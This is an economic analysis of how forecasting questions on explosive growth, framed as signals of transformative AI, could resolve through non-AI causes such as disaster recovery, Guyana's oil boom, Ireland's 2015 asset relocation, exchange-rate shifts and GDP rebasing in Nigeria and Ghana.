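Recovery from a catastrophe could meet a growth threshold more easily than wartime mobilisation could. Suppose that world output starts at 100, falls to 50 and returns to 100 over the next four years. This doubling would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's criterion, even though people had only rebuilt what they had before. If the recovery took one year, it would count as a fast takeoff.

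The fall doesn't need to be as large as a half, because an economy that gets back to its old trend ends up above its old peak. Suppose that output falls by a fraction *d* in one year and is back on a trend of *t* a year four years later. By then five years have passed since the peak, so output is (1 + *t*)⁵ times the peak. For that to be double the low point,

*d* ≥ 1 − (1 + *t*)⁵ / 2

With a 3% trend, the required fall is 42%. For a doubling in eight years, the exponent is nine and the required fall is 35%.

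Recovery from a collapse would not meet the threshold by itself if output at the end of the interval had to be at least twice its highest level in any year up to the start. After a fall from 100 to 50, output would have to reach 200, while recovery alone would only return it to 100.

AI Impacts ran into the same problem when it searched history for doublings that were faster than Christiano's pattern allows. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a likely earlier one around the time farming began. World output also doubled in the three centuries after 1300, with no doubling in the 1,200 years before. This didn't count, because there had been an earlier doubling within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. AI Impacts also noted that output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and that the doubling after 1300 was perhaps a different kind of case from the ones it was interested in. This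 amounts to applying a peak-relative rule by judgement, after the fact. The figures are all very rough, since nobody was recording world output at the time.

Christiano's criterion is also an open forecasting question, Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), which had a forecast of 57% in 2025. A simpler question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020), asks only whether such a doubling will happen before 2050, and its forecast was 43%. If both questions covered the same period and counted "neither happens" as a "no", the first probability couldn't be higher than the second. Forecasters probably read the first question as asking which doubling would come first if there is one. On either question, a post-catastrophe recovery would seem to meet the threshold unless the resolver considered the level of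 output from which growth started.

### Recovery after a global catastrophe

Very little research bears on how likely a world rebound of that size is. Existential Crunch's *End time economics*, a January 2026 literature review, found only one study that tried to model the effect of a nuclear war on the global economy, and that study dealt mostly with food. It simulated a war between India and Pakistan that cooled the planet by 2–4°C, and estimated that the world's calorie supply would fall by 10–12%. In the model, food prices rose sharply but soon came down as farmers switched to staple crops. However, the model left out the destruction caused by the bombs and assumed that world trade would continue unchanged, so the quick recovery is partly a result of its assumptions.

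Florian Jehn, the review's author, also co-wrote a study based on historical cases, from hurricanes to the Second World War, in which the destruction of factories reduced industrial output. It estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would destroy about 3% of the world's industrial capacity, and that the explosions alone would cut industrial output by 24%. Output would fall much more than capacity because factories depend on one another.

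If total world output also fell by 24%, a full recovery would require growth of 31.6%, by the *d*/(1 − *d*) rule. That would narrowly meet a 30% threshold that has no clause about the previous peak, but only if the world recovered within a year. It would fall well short of Christiano's four-year doubling. But the estimate covers only industry and leaves out failed harvests and the collapse of trade, so the total loss could be much larger.

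Japan and Germany recovered strongly after 1945, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their old populations in about ten years. Existential Crunch doubts that these recoveries are a good guide to recovery from a global catastrophe, because the largest bombs today are far more powerful. Countries recovering from a war also usually have an undamaged world around them. Donors pledged $5 billion to rebuild Bosnia, which still took years to get back to 60% of its pre-war level, and Libya could sell its oil as soon as production resumed. After a global catastrophe, there might be nobody to lend money, sell machinery or buy exports.

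Deaths would also hold total output down. Economic models usually take population size as given, which makes little sense for a catastrophe that kills a large part of the population. The survivors might eventually produce as much per person as before, while total output stayed far below its old peak.

A doubling from the low point over four or eight years is easier to imagine than a complete recovery within one, at least after a collapse that left most people alive, but nobody has the data to estimate its probability reliably. A collapse could also decide some wagers without any recovery, because some, such as the one between the economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, also pay out on a collapse. For other questions, a clause about the previous peak is easy to add and saves forecasters from guessing how fast the world would rebuild after a nuclear war.

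## Guyana and other oil booms in small economies

Guyana's economy grew by an average of 47% a year from 2022 to 2024, the highest rate in the world, according to the IMF's *Guyana* (2025). The country has roughly a million people, and a consortium led by ExxonMobil began pumping oil off its coast in December 2019. Guyana's economic output has set a new record every year since, so the growth wasn't a recovery from a slump, and measuring it from the previous peak gives the same figure as measuring it from the previous year.

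### What one vessel does to a small economy

Before the oil, Guyana lived on farming, mining and construction, and grew slowly. The IMF's *Guyana* (2018) gives growth of 2.1% for 2017.

The consortium drills wells into the seabed and connects them to a large vessel, which processes the oil and stores it until tankers collect it. Because the vessel arrives from abroad ready to work, a country with no oil industry of its own can add more than 100,000 barrels a day within months. The vessel's arrival adds little to GDP because it counts as both investment and an import, and statisticians subtract imports.

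The oil is what raises GDP, even though foreign companies pump it. An oilfield buys in little compared with what it sells, so most of the value of each barrel counts. The growth that a new field causes is then roughly

growth = value the field adds in a year / output of the whole economy the year before

Guyana's finance minister reports in *Budget 2026* (Singh, 2026) that the smallest of the country's four oil vessels produced about 134,300 barrels a day in 2025. This is worth $3.4 billion a year at the 2025 average price of $69 a barrel. Guyana's total output in 2019 was about $5 billion, so one vessel of this size could have raised the 2019 figure by more than half, even after running costs. The same vessel would add about 0.01% to the output of the United States.

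Oil booms of this kind happen only in small countries because they require very high output per person. Guyana now produces about 0.9 barrels a day for each inhabitant. To match that, the United States would have to produce about 300 million barrels a day, roughly three times what the whole world produces.

A vessel adds to growth only while its output is rising, however much oil it pumps. Guyana has kept growing because the consortium has kept adding vessels: a second in February 2022, a third in November 2023 and a fourth, the One Guyana, in August 2025.

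A vessel that starts partway through a year also raises growth in the next one. The One Guyana averaged just under 191,000 barrels a day once it was running, but it ran for less than five months of 2025, so it added only about 76,000 barrels a day to the year's average. If all four vessels kept the same pace through 2026, national oil output would rise another 16%.

Real growth depends on the number of barrels produced, not on their price. The oil price fell by 14.5% in 2025, and Guyana earned 1.1% less from crude exports than in 2024. But the volume of those exports rose by 15.8%, and the economy grew by 19.3%.

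All the oil also counts towards GDP growth, regardless of how much of the money stays in the country. According to Singh, the government deposited about $2.5 billion of oil revenue in its savings fund in 2025, which was 14% of what crude exports earned.

### Guyana's growth since 2020

The table compares total growth with growth in the non-oil economy. Total growth for 2020 to 2022 comes from the World Bank's growth series. The rows for 2023 and 2027 come from the World Bank's *Guyana*, a country note of April 2026. The 2024 row comes from News Room's *BUDGET 2026* (2026), and the 2025 row comes from Singh. The 2026 row is the government's September forecast, as reported in Kaieteur News' *Pres. Ali touts 33.3% half-year growth* (2026), which also identifies the early years when the non-oil economy grew.

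| Year | Real growth | Non-oil growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 43.5% | negative |
| 2021 | 20.1% | positive |
| 2022 | about 63% | positive |
| 2023 | 33.8% | 12.3% |
| 2024 | 43.6% | 13.1% |
| 2025 | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 20.8% | 10.2% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 23.5% | 9.5% |

Most of Guyana's 43.6% growth in 2024 came from oil. The oil sector grew by 57.7% that year, according to NCB Capital Markets' *Guyana's Economy Expanded 19.3% in 2025, Despite Cooling Oil Sector Growth*. Total growth is the average of oil and non-oil growth, weighted by each part's share of output the year before. For oil growth of 57.7% and non-oil growth of 13.1% to average 43.6%, oil must have made up about 68% of output in 2023. Oil therefore contributed 39.5 percentage points of the growth in 2024, and the rest of the economy about four.

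Growth slowed in 2025 because the only new vessel didn't start producing oil until August. The economy grew by just 7.5% in the first half of that year. Growth in the first half of 2026, measured against that weak half, was 33.3%. If the government's forecast of 20.8% for the whole of 2026 is right, growth in the second half will be only about 10%. A question that asked for "growth of 30%" without specifying a full calendar year could have resolved "yes" on the half-year figure.

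Forecasts of Guyana's growth in 2026 have also risen substantially. In January the government expected 16.2% (OilNOW, *Oil to remain dominant driver of Guyana’s 16.2% growth in 2026*). By October the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean expected 22% (Kaieteur News, *ECLAC projects 22% growth for Guyana this year*, 2026). The IMF projects 22.3% (Prior, *IMF Projects 22.3% GDP Growth For Guyana*, 2026). The World Bank expects two more vessels in 2027 and growth of 21.2% in 2028.

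The World Bank puts growth in 2025 at 15.4%, almost four percentage points below the government's figure. The two agree on the non-oil economy but differ over oil. The World Bank estimates that real oil output grew by 15.8%, exactly the increase in barrels, from 225.4 million to 261.1 million. Singh puts growth in the oil and gas sector at 21%. A question with a 17% threshold for overall growth would resolve "yes" using the government's figure but "no" using the World Bank's.

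### Questions about "any country"

Despite these disputes, Guyana does produce several times as much as it did in 2019, and its non-oil economy has grown quickly too. The IMF saw no clear signs of overheating when it reviewed the economy in 2026, according to Ignite News' *No clear overheating or competitiveness pressures in Guyana's economy, IMF says* (2026). Neither the word "real" in a question nor a clause about the previous peak will exclude growth like this.

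A yearly forecasting question on whether any country's output would grow by at least 30% would have resolved "yes" every year from 2020 to 2024. Guyana met the threshold in every year except 2021, when the Maldives and Libya met it as their economies rebounded. Forecasters would have scored better by checking ExxonMobil's construction schedule for Guyana than by thinking about AI.

A single country can also pass Cotra's test, in which output more than doubles within four years, without AI. Guyana's output rose to about 3.7 times its starting level over each of the four-year periods that began in 2019, 2020 and 2021. If the World Bank's estimates and forecasts are right, it will only just double again between 2024 and 2028.

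Equatorial Guinea, in Central Africa, had a similar oil boom before Guyana did. It had about half a million people when the offshore Zafiro field started producing in 1996, also through a floating vessel. According to World Bank data, the economy grew by about 67% that year and about 150% in 1997, so output more than quadrupled in two years. Growth in 1997 alone would have met a test that required output to double in twelve months.

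Equatorial Guinea's output has shrunk in most years since 2013 as its oil fields have run down. Question writers could try to exclude oil booms by requiring growth to last, but Guyana's boom is already in its seventh year, so the required period would have to be long. A question that took a decade to resolve would be of little use to someone who wanted an early sign of transformative AI.

### Why the world figure barely moves

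A country's contribution to world growth is its share of world output multiplied by its own growth rate. The World Bank puts Guyana's 2025 GDP at $26.4 billion, which is 0.025% of world output in 2023. Its share of 2025 output is slightly smaller because the world economy has grown since 2023.

With that share, Guyana's growth of 43.6% adds about 0.01 percentage points to world growth. World growth of 2.90% would become 2.91%, and both round to 2.9%. Guyana's economy would have to become 41 times as large within a year to add a full percentage point.

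Such booms could raise world growth to 30% only if most of the world had one at once. If some countries grew by 43.6% and all the others by 3%, the first group would have to account for two-thirds of world output. Oil couldn't drive growth on that scale, because there wouldn't be enough buyers if every country expanded production as fast as Guyana. Guyana can sell everything it pumps because it supplies less than 1% of the world's oil.

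According to Singh, the Caribbean grew by 12.1% in 2024. The forecast for 2026 is 8.2%, but only 1.9% excluding Guyana and Haiti. Guyana's oil production could therefore determine the answer to a question about the fastest-growing region.

### Trying to filter out the oil producers

An oil boom in a small economy won't push world growth past a threshold, but a question about world growth may resolve late. If AI transforms one country's economy first, a question about single countries should resolve sooner, so question writers have a reason to keep such questions and look for a filter that excludes countries like Guyana.

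A forecasting question could set a minimum population to exclude small oil economies. With a floor of one million, Guyana's exclusion would depend on the source, since the World Bank puts its population at 0.8 million and the IMF at 1.024 million. A floor of five million would clearly exclude Guyana, and would have excluded Equatorial Guinea in the 1990s.

That population minimum would not have excluded Azerbaijan, which had about 8.5 million people in 2006. Its economy grew by 34.5% that year, according to World Bank data, as a new pipeline carried oil from its Caspian fields to the Mediterranean. Azerbaijan had lost more than half of its output in the early 1990s, so a clause counting only growth above the previous peak could have reduced this figure, but oil had largely made up the loss by 2005. Libya, with about seven million people, would also meet the minimum.

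Raising the minimum population to ten million would have excluded Azerbaijan in 2006, though its population has since grown past that level. Oil exporters well above it, such as Iraq, Angola and Nigeria, have so many people that one new oil field affects growth much less, but they could still grow very fast after a war.

**A minimum level of development.** The UN's Human Development Index scores countries from 0 to 1 on life expectancy, schooling and income per person, and classes a score of 0.8 or more as "very high". Guyana scored 0.776 for 2023. Income no longer keeps it below 0.8, since GDP per person is now about $31,600, but life expectancy is only 70 years. A few more years of oil-funded hospitals and schools could raise its score past 0.8 before the boom ends.

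This filter would exclude Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Azerbaijan as it was in 2006, but it would admit the rich Gulf states. Qatar grew by about 26% in 2006 as it expanded its natural gas exports, which is enough to meet a 20% threshold. Kuwait grew even faster after the Iraqi occupation and would also pass the filter today. Ireland, whose growth in 2015 came from relocated corporate assets, would pass too.

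One Manifold market covers "developed" countries, a term people define in different ways. If it means "high-income", Guyana has qualified as developed since 2023.

Limiting the question to a list of large economies named in advance, such as the G20 members, is the best way to keep an oil boom from meeting the threshold. Guyana, Equatorial Guinea, Azerbaijan, Qatar, Kuwait and Libya are not members. Saudi Arabia is the member most dependent on oil. If oil made up 30% of its real output and it raised production by a third, from nine to twelve million barrels a day, this would add ten percentage points to growth, enough to meet a threshold of 8% but not one of 20%.

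Limiting a question to rich countries excludes non-AI booms less reliably than limiting it to large ones. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, includes Norway, whose economy is too diverse for a new oil field to produce 20% growth, but it also includes Ireland, whose GDP has grown faster than that for reasons unrelated to AI. Any fixed list would also miss an AI boom that began in a small economy outside it.

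The most direct fix is to use non-oil GDP. Guyana's non-oil economy grew by between 12% and 15% a year from 2023 to 2025, so it would have met a 10% threshold every year but missed thresholds of 20% and 30%.

Guyana's non-oil growth also depends partly on oil. The government withdrew 55% more from its oil fund in 2025 than in 2024 and spent heavily on roads, bridges and other public works, and construction grew by 31%. Non-oil GDP excludes oil production but still includes what the government builds with oil revenue. It also includes all other mining. Guyana's bauxite mining grew by 53.4% in 2025, and in a country with a larger deposit, a new mine could raise growth as the oilfields did in Guyana. Libya and Kuwait might meet a non-oil growth threshold after a war, since shops and building sites would reopen along with the wells.

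A question about "any country" would also be harder to write using non-oil figures. Countries that depend on oil usually publish one, but most others don't, and definitions vary. Some countries may count a refinery or a gas-processing plant as manufacturing. The question would need a rule for each of these cases, whereas a population floor or a list of countries can be stated in one line.

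## Ireland in 2015: growth from relocated corporate assets

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported that the Irish economy had grown by 26.3% in 2015, after adjusting for inflation. Its first estimate, in *Quarterly National Accounts Balance of Payments* (2016), had been 7.8%. Revisions have since lowered the 26.3% figure to 24.6%, according to FRED's *National Accounts*, a copy of an OECD series. That still meets a 20% growth threshold, and is faster than the US economy grew in any year of the Second World War.

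Ireland's growth in 2015 came from neither an oil discovery nor a recovery from a slump. Quarterly figures in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product for Ireland* put 2014 output about 4% above its 2007 peak, so measuring growth from the previous peak gives the same result. Most of the jump came in the first quarter of 2015, when output rose 20% from the previous quarter before seasonal adjustment, an annualised rate of 105%.

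In *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016), a press statement, the CSO called Ireland's 26.3% GDP growth in 2015 unprecedented among OECD economies. It also reported ordinary rises of 4.5% in household consumption and 2.6% in employment. GDP grew much faster because a few multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property to Ireland.

### Who counts as the producer

National accountants credit output to the company that owns the goods during production, even if another company makes them. *Irish GDP Growth in 2015* (Khder, Montornès and Ragache, 2020) explains how this rule affected Irish GDP through contract manufacturing. In this arrangement, an Irish company can buy components abroad, pay a factory in a second country to assemble them, and sell the finished goods in a third. The goods never enter Ireland, but the Irish company owns them until the sale, so its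 margin counts towards Irish GDP.

The size of that margin depends on who owns the patents. In an example with invented numbers, an Irish subsidiary sells phones for €500 each, and a Chinese factory assembles them.

| Per phone | Patents owned abroad | Patents owned in Ireland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale price | €500 | €500 |
| Components | −€200 | −€200 |
| Fee to the Chinese factory | −€20 | −€20 |
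| Royalty for use of the patents | −€230 | €0 |
| Added to Irish GDP | €50 | €280 |

Moving the patents raises the Irish figure more than fivefold, although the factory, the phone and the customer are unchanged. If the group also transfers ownership of the phones from a subsidiary in another country to the Irish subsidiary, the whole €280 is new to the Irish accounts.

Khder and colleagues report that Irish exports of goods processed abroad rose from €18.6 billion in 2014 to €78.6 billion in 2015. This accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase in goods exports. The CSO's *NIE 2016 Frequently Asked Questions* puts the rise in Ireland's trade surplus at €45 billion, from €35 billion to €80 billion. Not every company had moved its patents, though, and Irish royalty payments to other countries also rose by about €20 billion, in line with their earlier trend.

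The arrival of the assets did not itself raise GDP, although they were worth €300 billion, more than the country produced in a year. When an Irish company buys a patent from abroad, the purchase counts as both investment and an import, and the two cancel out, as they did for Guyana's oil vessels. When a company moves its entire balance sheet to Ireland, statisticians add the assets to the capital stock without recording a transaction. In either case, GDP rises only when the assets start to earn money.

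Companies had a tax incentive to move assets to Ireland. Its corporate tax rate was 12.5%, compared with an average of around 22% in the European Union. Ireland was also closing a loophole called the "Double Irish", while letting companies deduct the cost of intangible assets from all the income those assets earned, instead of 80% of it. Khder and colleagues say this made an effective tax rate of zero possible. Confidentiality rules prevent the CSO from naming the companies, but Khder and colleagues cite research that identifies Apple as one of them.

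### Depreciation and gross product

Gross domestic product is "gross" because statisticians do not subtract depreciation, the value that assets lose as they age or wear out. When an Irish company pays a royalty to a foreign one, statisticians subtract it from GDP because it is a payment for a service. If the Irish company owns the patent instead, they record the patent's cost as depreciation and do not subtract it.

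Depreciation in Ireland rose from €30 billion in 2014 to €57 billion in 2015. The CSO's figures show where the extra GDP of €67 billion, at current prices, went:

- €27 billion was depreciation.
- €26 billion was additional income, mostly profits, owed to foreign owners.
- €14 billion was left as net national income, which is what a country's residents earn after depreciation.

Ireland's gross national product (GNP) also grew enough in 2015 to meet a 10% threshold. The CSO now puts that growth at 14.1%. GNP leaves out profits owed to foreigners, but statisticians calculate those profits after depreciation, so the extra €27 billion stayed in Irish GNP.

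### Why adjusting for inflation does not help

According to the CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*, Irish GDP grew by 34.8% in 2015 at current prices. Most of this growth remained after adjusting for prices, with real GDP up 24.5%.

Real growth measures changes in quantity, and the quantities recorded in Ireland did change. If a company had sold a million phones through its Irish subsidiary one year and five million the next, at the same price, Irish phone output would have risen fivefold in real terms. Adjusting for prices would not remove the four million phones that would have counted as another country's output a year earlier. A forecasting question that specifies real growth could therefore still be met through relocation, though not through inflation.

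### Measures that leave the multinationals out

In September 2016, the CSO convened a review group chaired by Philip Lane, the governor of Ireland's central bank. It published the group's report the following February (CSO, 2017). GDP remained the standard measure because EU law requires it, but the group recommended two additions.

To calculate modified gross national income, or GNI*, the CSO starts with gross national income, which is close to GNP. It then subtracts depreciation on imported intellectual property and on aircraft owned by leasing companies, as well as the profits of foreign companies that have moved only their headquarters to Ireland.

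Modified domestic demand adds up spending by households, government and investors in Ireland, but leaves out imported intellectual property and the leasing companies' aircraft. It also leaves out exports, so contract manufacturing doesn't affect it directly.

The table compares these measures in 2015 and in 2025, another year in which multinationals lifted GDP. The 2025 figures come from the CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026).

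| Measure | Real growth in 2015 | Real growth in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | 24.5% | 8.0% |
| Net national income | −4.3% | 6.2% |
| GNI* | −1.6% | 4.7% |
| Modified domestic demand | 4.8% | 4.7% |

The 4.8% rise in modified domestic demand in 2015 fits the figures for consumption and employment, but the 1.6% real fall in GNI* does not. GNI* rose by 8.8% at current prices, so a real fall of that size implies that prices rose by almost 11%. Yet retail sales rose by 8.2% in volume and only 6.9% in value, so shop prices were falling. The discrepancy is probably due to the difficulty of finding suitable prices for the intangible assets whose depreciation the CSO subtracts. In its 2019 *Information Notice*, the CSO explains that it designed GNI* to measure the size of the economy at current prices and added a real version later because users wanted one.

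Modified domestic demand is therefore the safer choice for a question about Irish growth, but it would largely miss a boom in AI products that Irish companies sold abroad. It is also an Irish measure, so it does not work for a question about "any country". Net national income is comparable across countries, and by that measure Ireland's growth in 2015 was below 20%, even at current prices. It also excludes foreign oil companies' profits in a country like Guyana. But it would understate an AI boom that depended on chips and data centres with short working lives, because it subtracts their depreciation.

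### Drugs, tariffs and growth in 2025

Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) has published three estimates of GDP growth for 2025. The first, in January 2026, was almost 13% (The Irish Times, *Economy grows by almost 13% in GDP terms last year*, 2026). The CSO (2026) lowered it to 12.3% in March and to 8.0% in July. A question with a 10% threshold would have resolved "yes" on either of the first two estimates and "no" on the third. With an 8% threshold, the answer on the July estimate depends on rounding, because the unrounded figure is 7.97%.

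Part of the growth came from companies rushing goods to the United States before new tariffs took effect. Ireland's finance minister gave this explanation for the high GDP figures in the first half of the year, according to the public broadcaster RTÉ. The Irish Times singles out ingredients for the weight-loss drugs Mounjaro and Zepbound. Unlike the phones in the example above, these ingredients are made in Ireland, though many of the sales would otherwise have come later.

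The official data support this explanation only in part. Goods exports grew by 15.4%, about twice as fast as exports overall. But industry, which includes pharmaceuticals, contributed only €20 billion of the €45 billion increase in real GDP. Information and communication contributed almost €17 billion, which tariffs on goods can't explain.

Irish GDP also swung sharply in 2026. It fell by 7.0% in the first quarter, according to the CSO's July figures, revised from a June estimate of a 12.1% fall. The Irish Examiner's *Domestic economy grows 3.1% in first six months of the year* (2026) reports that GDP grew by 10.2% in the second quarter, while modified domestic demand fell by 0.8%. Quarterly growth of 10.2% is 47% annualised.

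### What would keep Ireland out

A resolver could not have dismissed the 2015 figure as a mistake. In *Irish GDP revision* (2016), Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found the figure plausible and said it followed worldwide statistical rules. Eurostat also warned that the same thing could happen again if very large companies moved.

Excluding small or poor countries does little to stop growth like Ireland's from meeting a threshold. Ireland passes any test of development, so a repeat of its 2015 growth could count in a market about "developed" countries, like the one on Manifold. A minimum population of five million would have excluded Ireland in 2015, when it had 4.7 million people, but by 2023 it had 5.2 million, according to Worldometer's *Ireland GDP*.

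Requiring sustained growth would have worked better. Eurostat described the jump as a level shift, meaning that GDP moved to a higher level and then grew from there. Growth in 2016 was only 1.2%, so a requirement of 20% growth two years running would not have been met. An average over several years is less reliable, because one large jump can lift it above the threshold. Irish output rose by 50% from 2014 to 2018, or 10.6% a year, enough to meet a 10% threshold for average growth over four years. Ireland's GDP also grew by more than 16% in 2021, and because it had risen by about 7% in 2020, this was not a pandemic rebound.

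A question could also require a second statistic to rise. Household consumption grew by 4.5% in 2015, so a question that asked for 20% growth in GDP and 10% growth in consumption would have resolved "no". The drawback is that the extra output from a real AI boom might go into investment for some years before households consumed much more.

Relocation could also cause growth from AI to be recorded in the wrong country. An AI model is an intangible asset, and its owner could transfer it to an Irish subsidiary, as other companies did with their patents. Irish GDP might then jump because of software built in California and used elsewhere.

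### Why the world total barely changes

A transfer of this kind should cancel out when the GDP of all countries is added together. In the phone example, the €230 royalty counts as output in the country whose company owns the patents. When the patents move to Ireland, the original country's GDP falls by €230 per phone and Ireland's rises by the same amount. Eurostat made the same point about a move between two EU members, where one country's increase would match the other's decrease.

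Ireland's gain is not offset by a loss elsewhere if no other country had recorded the output before. John FitzGerald, an economist and member of the CSO's review group, suggested in The Irish Times' *'Leprechaun economics' set to change EU GDP calculations* that the companies may have moved from a tax haven whose national accounts left out their activity altogether. In that case, he estimated, the move raised measured world output by about 0.1% in 2015.

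A transfer can also raise one country's GDP without lowering another's if the two countries apply different rules. FitzGerald attributed Ireland's jump to a new UN framework that the United States had not yet adopted, so a transfer from the United States could have raised Irish GDP without lowering American GDP. The CSO disputes this explanation because the older European standard treated contract manufacturing the same way. Even so, two countries could both count the same output if their statisticians disagreed about who owned it.

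Ireland's GDP can affect the growth figures for a group of countries. Eurostat expected the 2015 revision to add 0.3–0.4% to the GDP of the euro area, of which Ireland made up about 2%. In June 2026 the CSO revised the first-quarter fall in Irish GDP from 2% to 12.1%, which helped lower euro-area growth for the quarter from 0.1% to −0.2%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Eurozone economy falls into decline as reduced Irish GDP sees data revised*.

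The effect on world growth is much smaller than the effect on Ireland's. If FitzGerald's figure of 0.1% for the world effect is right, raising world growth from 3% to 8% would take about fifty transfers as large as Ireland's in a single year. All of them would have to come from places where the output had never been counted in GDP.

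## Exchange rates, price weights and rebased accounts

Ireland's growth in 2015 came from companies' decisions. Statisticians' decisions can also move GDP, such as which currency to report it in, which year's prices to use and which activities to count. When statisticians change one of these choices, an economy can appear to grow by a third or more in a year without producing anything extra. Some of these changes affect every country at once, so they can move world GDP far more than Guyana or Ireland can.

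### Output in current dollars

A country's growth in current dollars combines its real growth with inflation and the movement of its currency:

growth in dollars = (1 + real growth) × (1 + inflation) × (1 + rise in the currency against the dollar) − 1

If a country has an ordinary year, with real growth of 2% and inflation of 3%, but its currency gains 15% against the dollar, its output in dollars rises by 20.8%. Exchange rates affect the world total less, because the United States produces about a quarter of it and US output is already measured in dollars. But if every country had the same growth and inflation and all other currencies gained 19% against the dollar, world output in dollars would still rise by 20%.

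The pandemic rebound also looks larger in current dollars. In 2021 the dollar total rose to 11% above its previous peak. Because it had fallen in 2020, its growth in 2021 was more than 11%, while real growth was 6.5%. A question with a 10% threshold would have resolved "yes" unless it specified real growth.

The gap is much wider in a country with high inflation. Figures in *Rebasing of Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, from Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics, imply that Nigerian output rose by 82% between 2019 and 2024 at current prices, but by only 6% at 2019 prices. In dollars, output fell from about $510 billion in 2013, according to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Nigeria's new GDP a sign of progress in shaping Africa's narrative* (2014), to $243 billion in 2024, according to Semafor's *Nigeria's GDP grows after recalculation* (2025). Output in naira more than quadrupled over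 that period, but the naira lost about 90% of its value against the dollar.

Asking about "real" growth accounts for inflation, but a question should also fix the exchange rate. Adjusting the 20.8% above only for US inflation of 3% would leave about 17%, most of it from the change in the exchange rate. The World Bank's constant-dollar series avoids this by fixing both prices and exchange rates at their 2015 levels.

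### New estimates of purchasing power

Converting output at purchasing power parity (PPP) also avoids exchange-rate swings, as the World Bank's *Global purchasing power parities data released for 2021* (2024) points out. But PPP rates are estimates. The International Comparison Program (ICP), which the World Bank coordinates, surveys what similar goods cost in each country, and a new round of surveys can change the measured size of whole economies.

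In December 2007 the ICP published results for 2005 that cut the estimate of China's output by 40%, from $8.8 trillion to $5.3 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008), which advises the US Congress. Two IMF economists, Elekdag and Lall (2008), in *Global Growth Estimates Trimmed After PPP Revisions*, explained that China had never taken part in the surveys before. For most developing countries, the previous benchmark dated from 1993 or earlier. They also gave the effect on each country's share of world output in 2007:

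| Country | Share before the revision | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| India | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| United States | 19.3% | 21.4% |

PPP figures are in US dollars, so the revision left American output unchanged. For the American share to rise from 19.3% to 21.4%, the world total must have fallen by about 10%. Comparing the old total for 2006 with the new total for 2007 would have shown the world economy shrinking by 5%, in a year when it grew by about that much. An upward revision of 10% would have shown growth of more than 15% for the same year.

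The new weights also changed the growth rate, even when old and new figures weren't mixed. China was growing much faster than the rest of the world, so giving it a smaller weight lowered the average. Elekdag and Lall report that the IMF's estimate of world growth in 2007 fell from 5.2% to 4.7%. Half a percentage point is too little to matter for a 20% threshold, but it could decide a question about whether world growth will exceed 5%.

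The latest round, for 2021, changed the figures far less. It added $1.4 trillion to China's output and raised it from 119% to 125% of the American level in 2022, according to the news site Asia Times. The addition was less than 1% of world output, which was $152 trillion in PPP terms in 2021. The previous survey was only four years old, and China had taken part in it.

The World Bank (2024) told the UN's Statistical Commission that it expected to publish the next results in 2027, including new PPP rates for 2024, revised rates for 2021 and extrapolations for 2025 and 2026. A question that uses PPP should therefore specify growth at constant PPP prices and take the figures for both years from the same release.

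Questions about a level of output need even more care. A question asking whether world output will exceed $150 trillion would already have resolved "yes" for 2021 at PPP, but at market exchange rates the total was only about $96 trillion. That total is implied by *The World Bank Released Results of International Comparison Program 2021*, from China's National Bureau of Statistics, which gives China's output as $17.81 trillion, or 18.5% of the world total. The bureau also says that PPP results are not official statistics, so a question that requires "official" figures might leave a resolver unsure whether PPP data qualify.

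### Rebasing in Ghana and Nigeria

When a statistical office rebases its accounts, it moves to a more recent base year and often adds industries that the old accounts missed. In November 2010, Ghana's statisticians raised their estimate of the country's 2006 output by about 60%, as the World Bank's *How do we manage revisions to GDP?* describes. On 6 April 2014, Nigeria's statistician-general presented an even larger revision that made the country the largest economy in Africa (Kale 2014, *Measuring Better*).

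Nigeria's old accounts used 1990 as their base year, while the new ones used 2010 and covered activities such as information services and entertainment more fully. The estimate for services in 2013 more than tripled. The table shows the effect on the whole economy, using figures from *Macro Economic Ratios after the Rebasing of Nigerias GDP* (2014), a Nigerian government presentation.

| Year | Increase in nominal GDP from the revision | Real growth, old accounts | Real growth, new accounts |
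| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 61% | | |
| 2011 | 68% | 7.43% | 5.31% |
| 2012 | 77% | 6.58% | 4.21% |
| 2013 | 89% | 6.89% | 5.49% |

The revision nearly doubled the measured size of the economy and lowered its real growth rate. Measured output did not jump between 2012 and 2013 because the bureau had revised both years, so growth in the new accounts compares two revised figures.

When a GDP series is only partly revised, false growth appears between the last unrevised year and the first revised one. In December 2014, Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics explained in *A Note on GDP Rebasing / Re-benchmarking Exercise* that its revision covered only 2010 onwards. The bureau was still recalculating earlier years, which it called a challenging task that few countries attempt for long historical series. Until it finished, a table of Nigerian output would have had an old figure for 2009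 next to a new one for 2010.

Suppose that the economy really grew by 5% in 2010, and set its output in 2009 at 100 in the old accounts:

| Figures used | 2009 | 2010 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old accounts for both years | 100 | 105 | 5% |
| Old for 2009, new for 2010 | 100 | 169 | 69% |
| New accounts, extended back using the old growth rate | 161 | 169 | 5% |

Joining the old level directly to the new one gives growth of 69%. A compiler can avoid this by starting from the new level and working backwards with the old growth rates to estimate what the new accounts would have shown for 2009.

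Nigeria rebased its accounts again in 2025, using 2019 as the base year. The revision raised nominal output by 41.7% for 2019 and 35.4% for 2024, according to Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics, while real growth in 2024 was 3.38%. The new series starts in 2019, so joining it to the old 2018 figure would show growth of more than 40%. Comparing figures from different compilers can have a similar effect. Semafor reported that the economy was 30% larger than previously estimated, comparing the new figure of $243 billion with the World Bank's earlier $187.8 billion for the same year. A resolver who mistook those for figures from successive years would find 29% growth.

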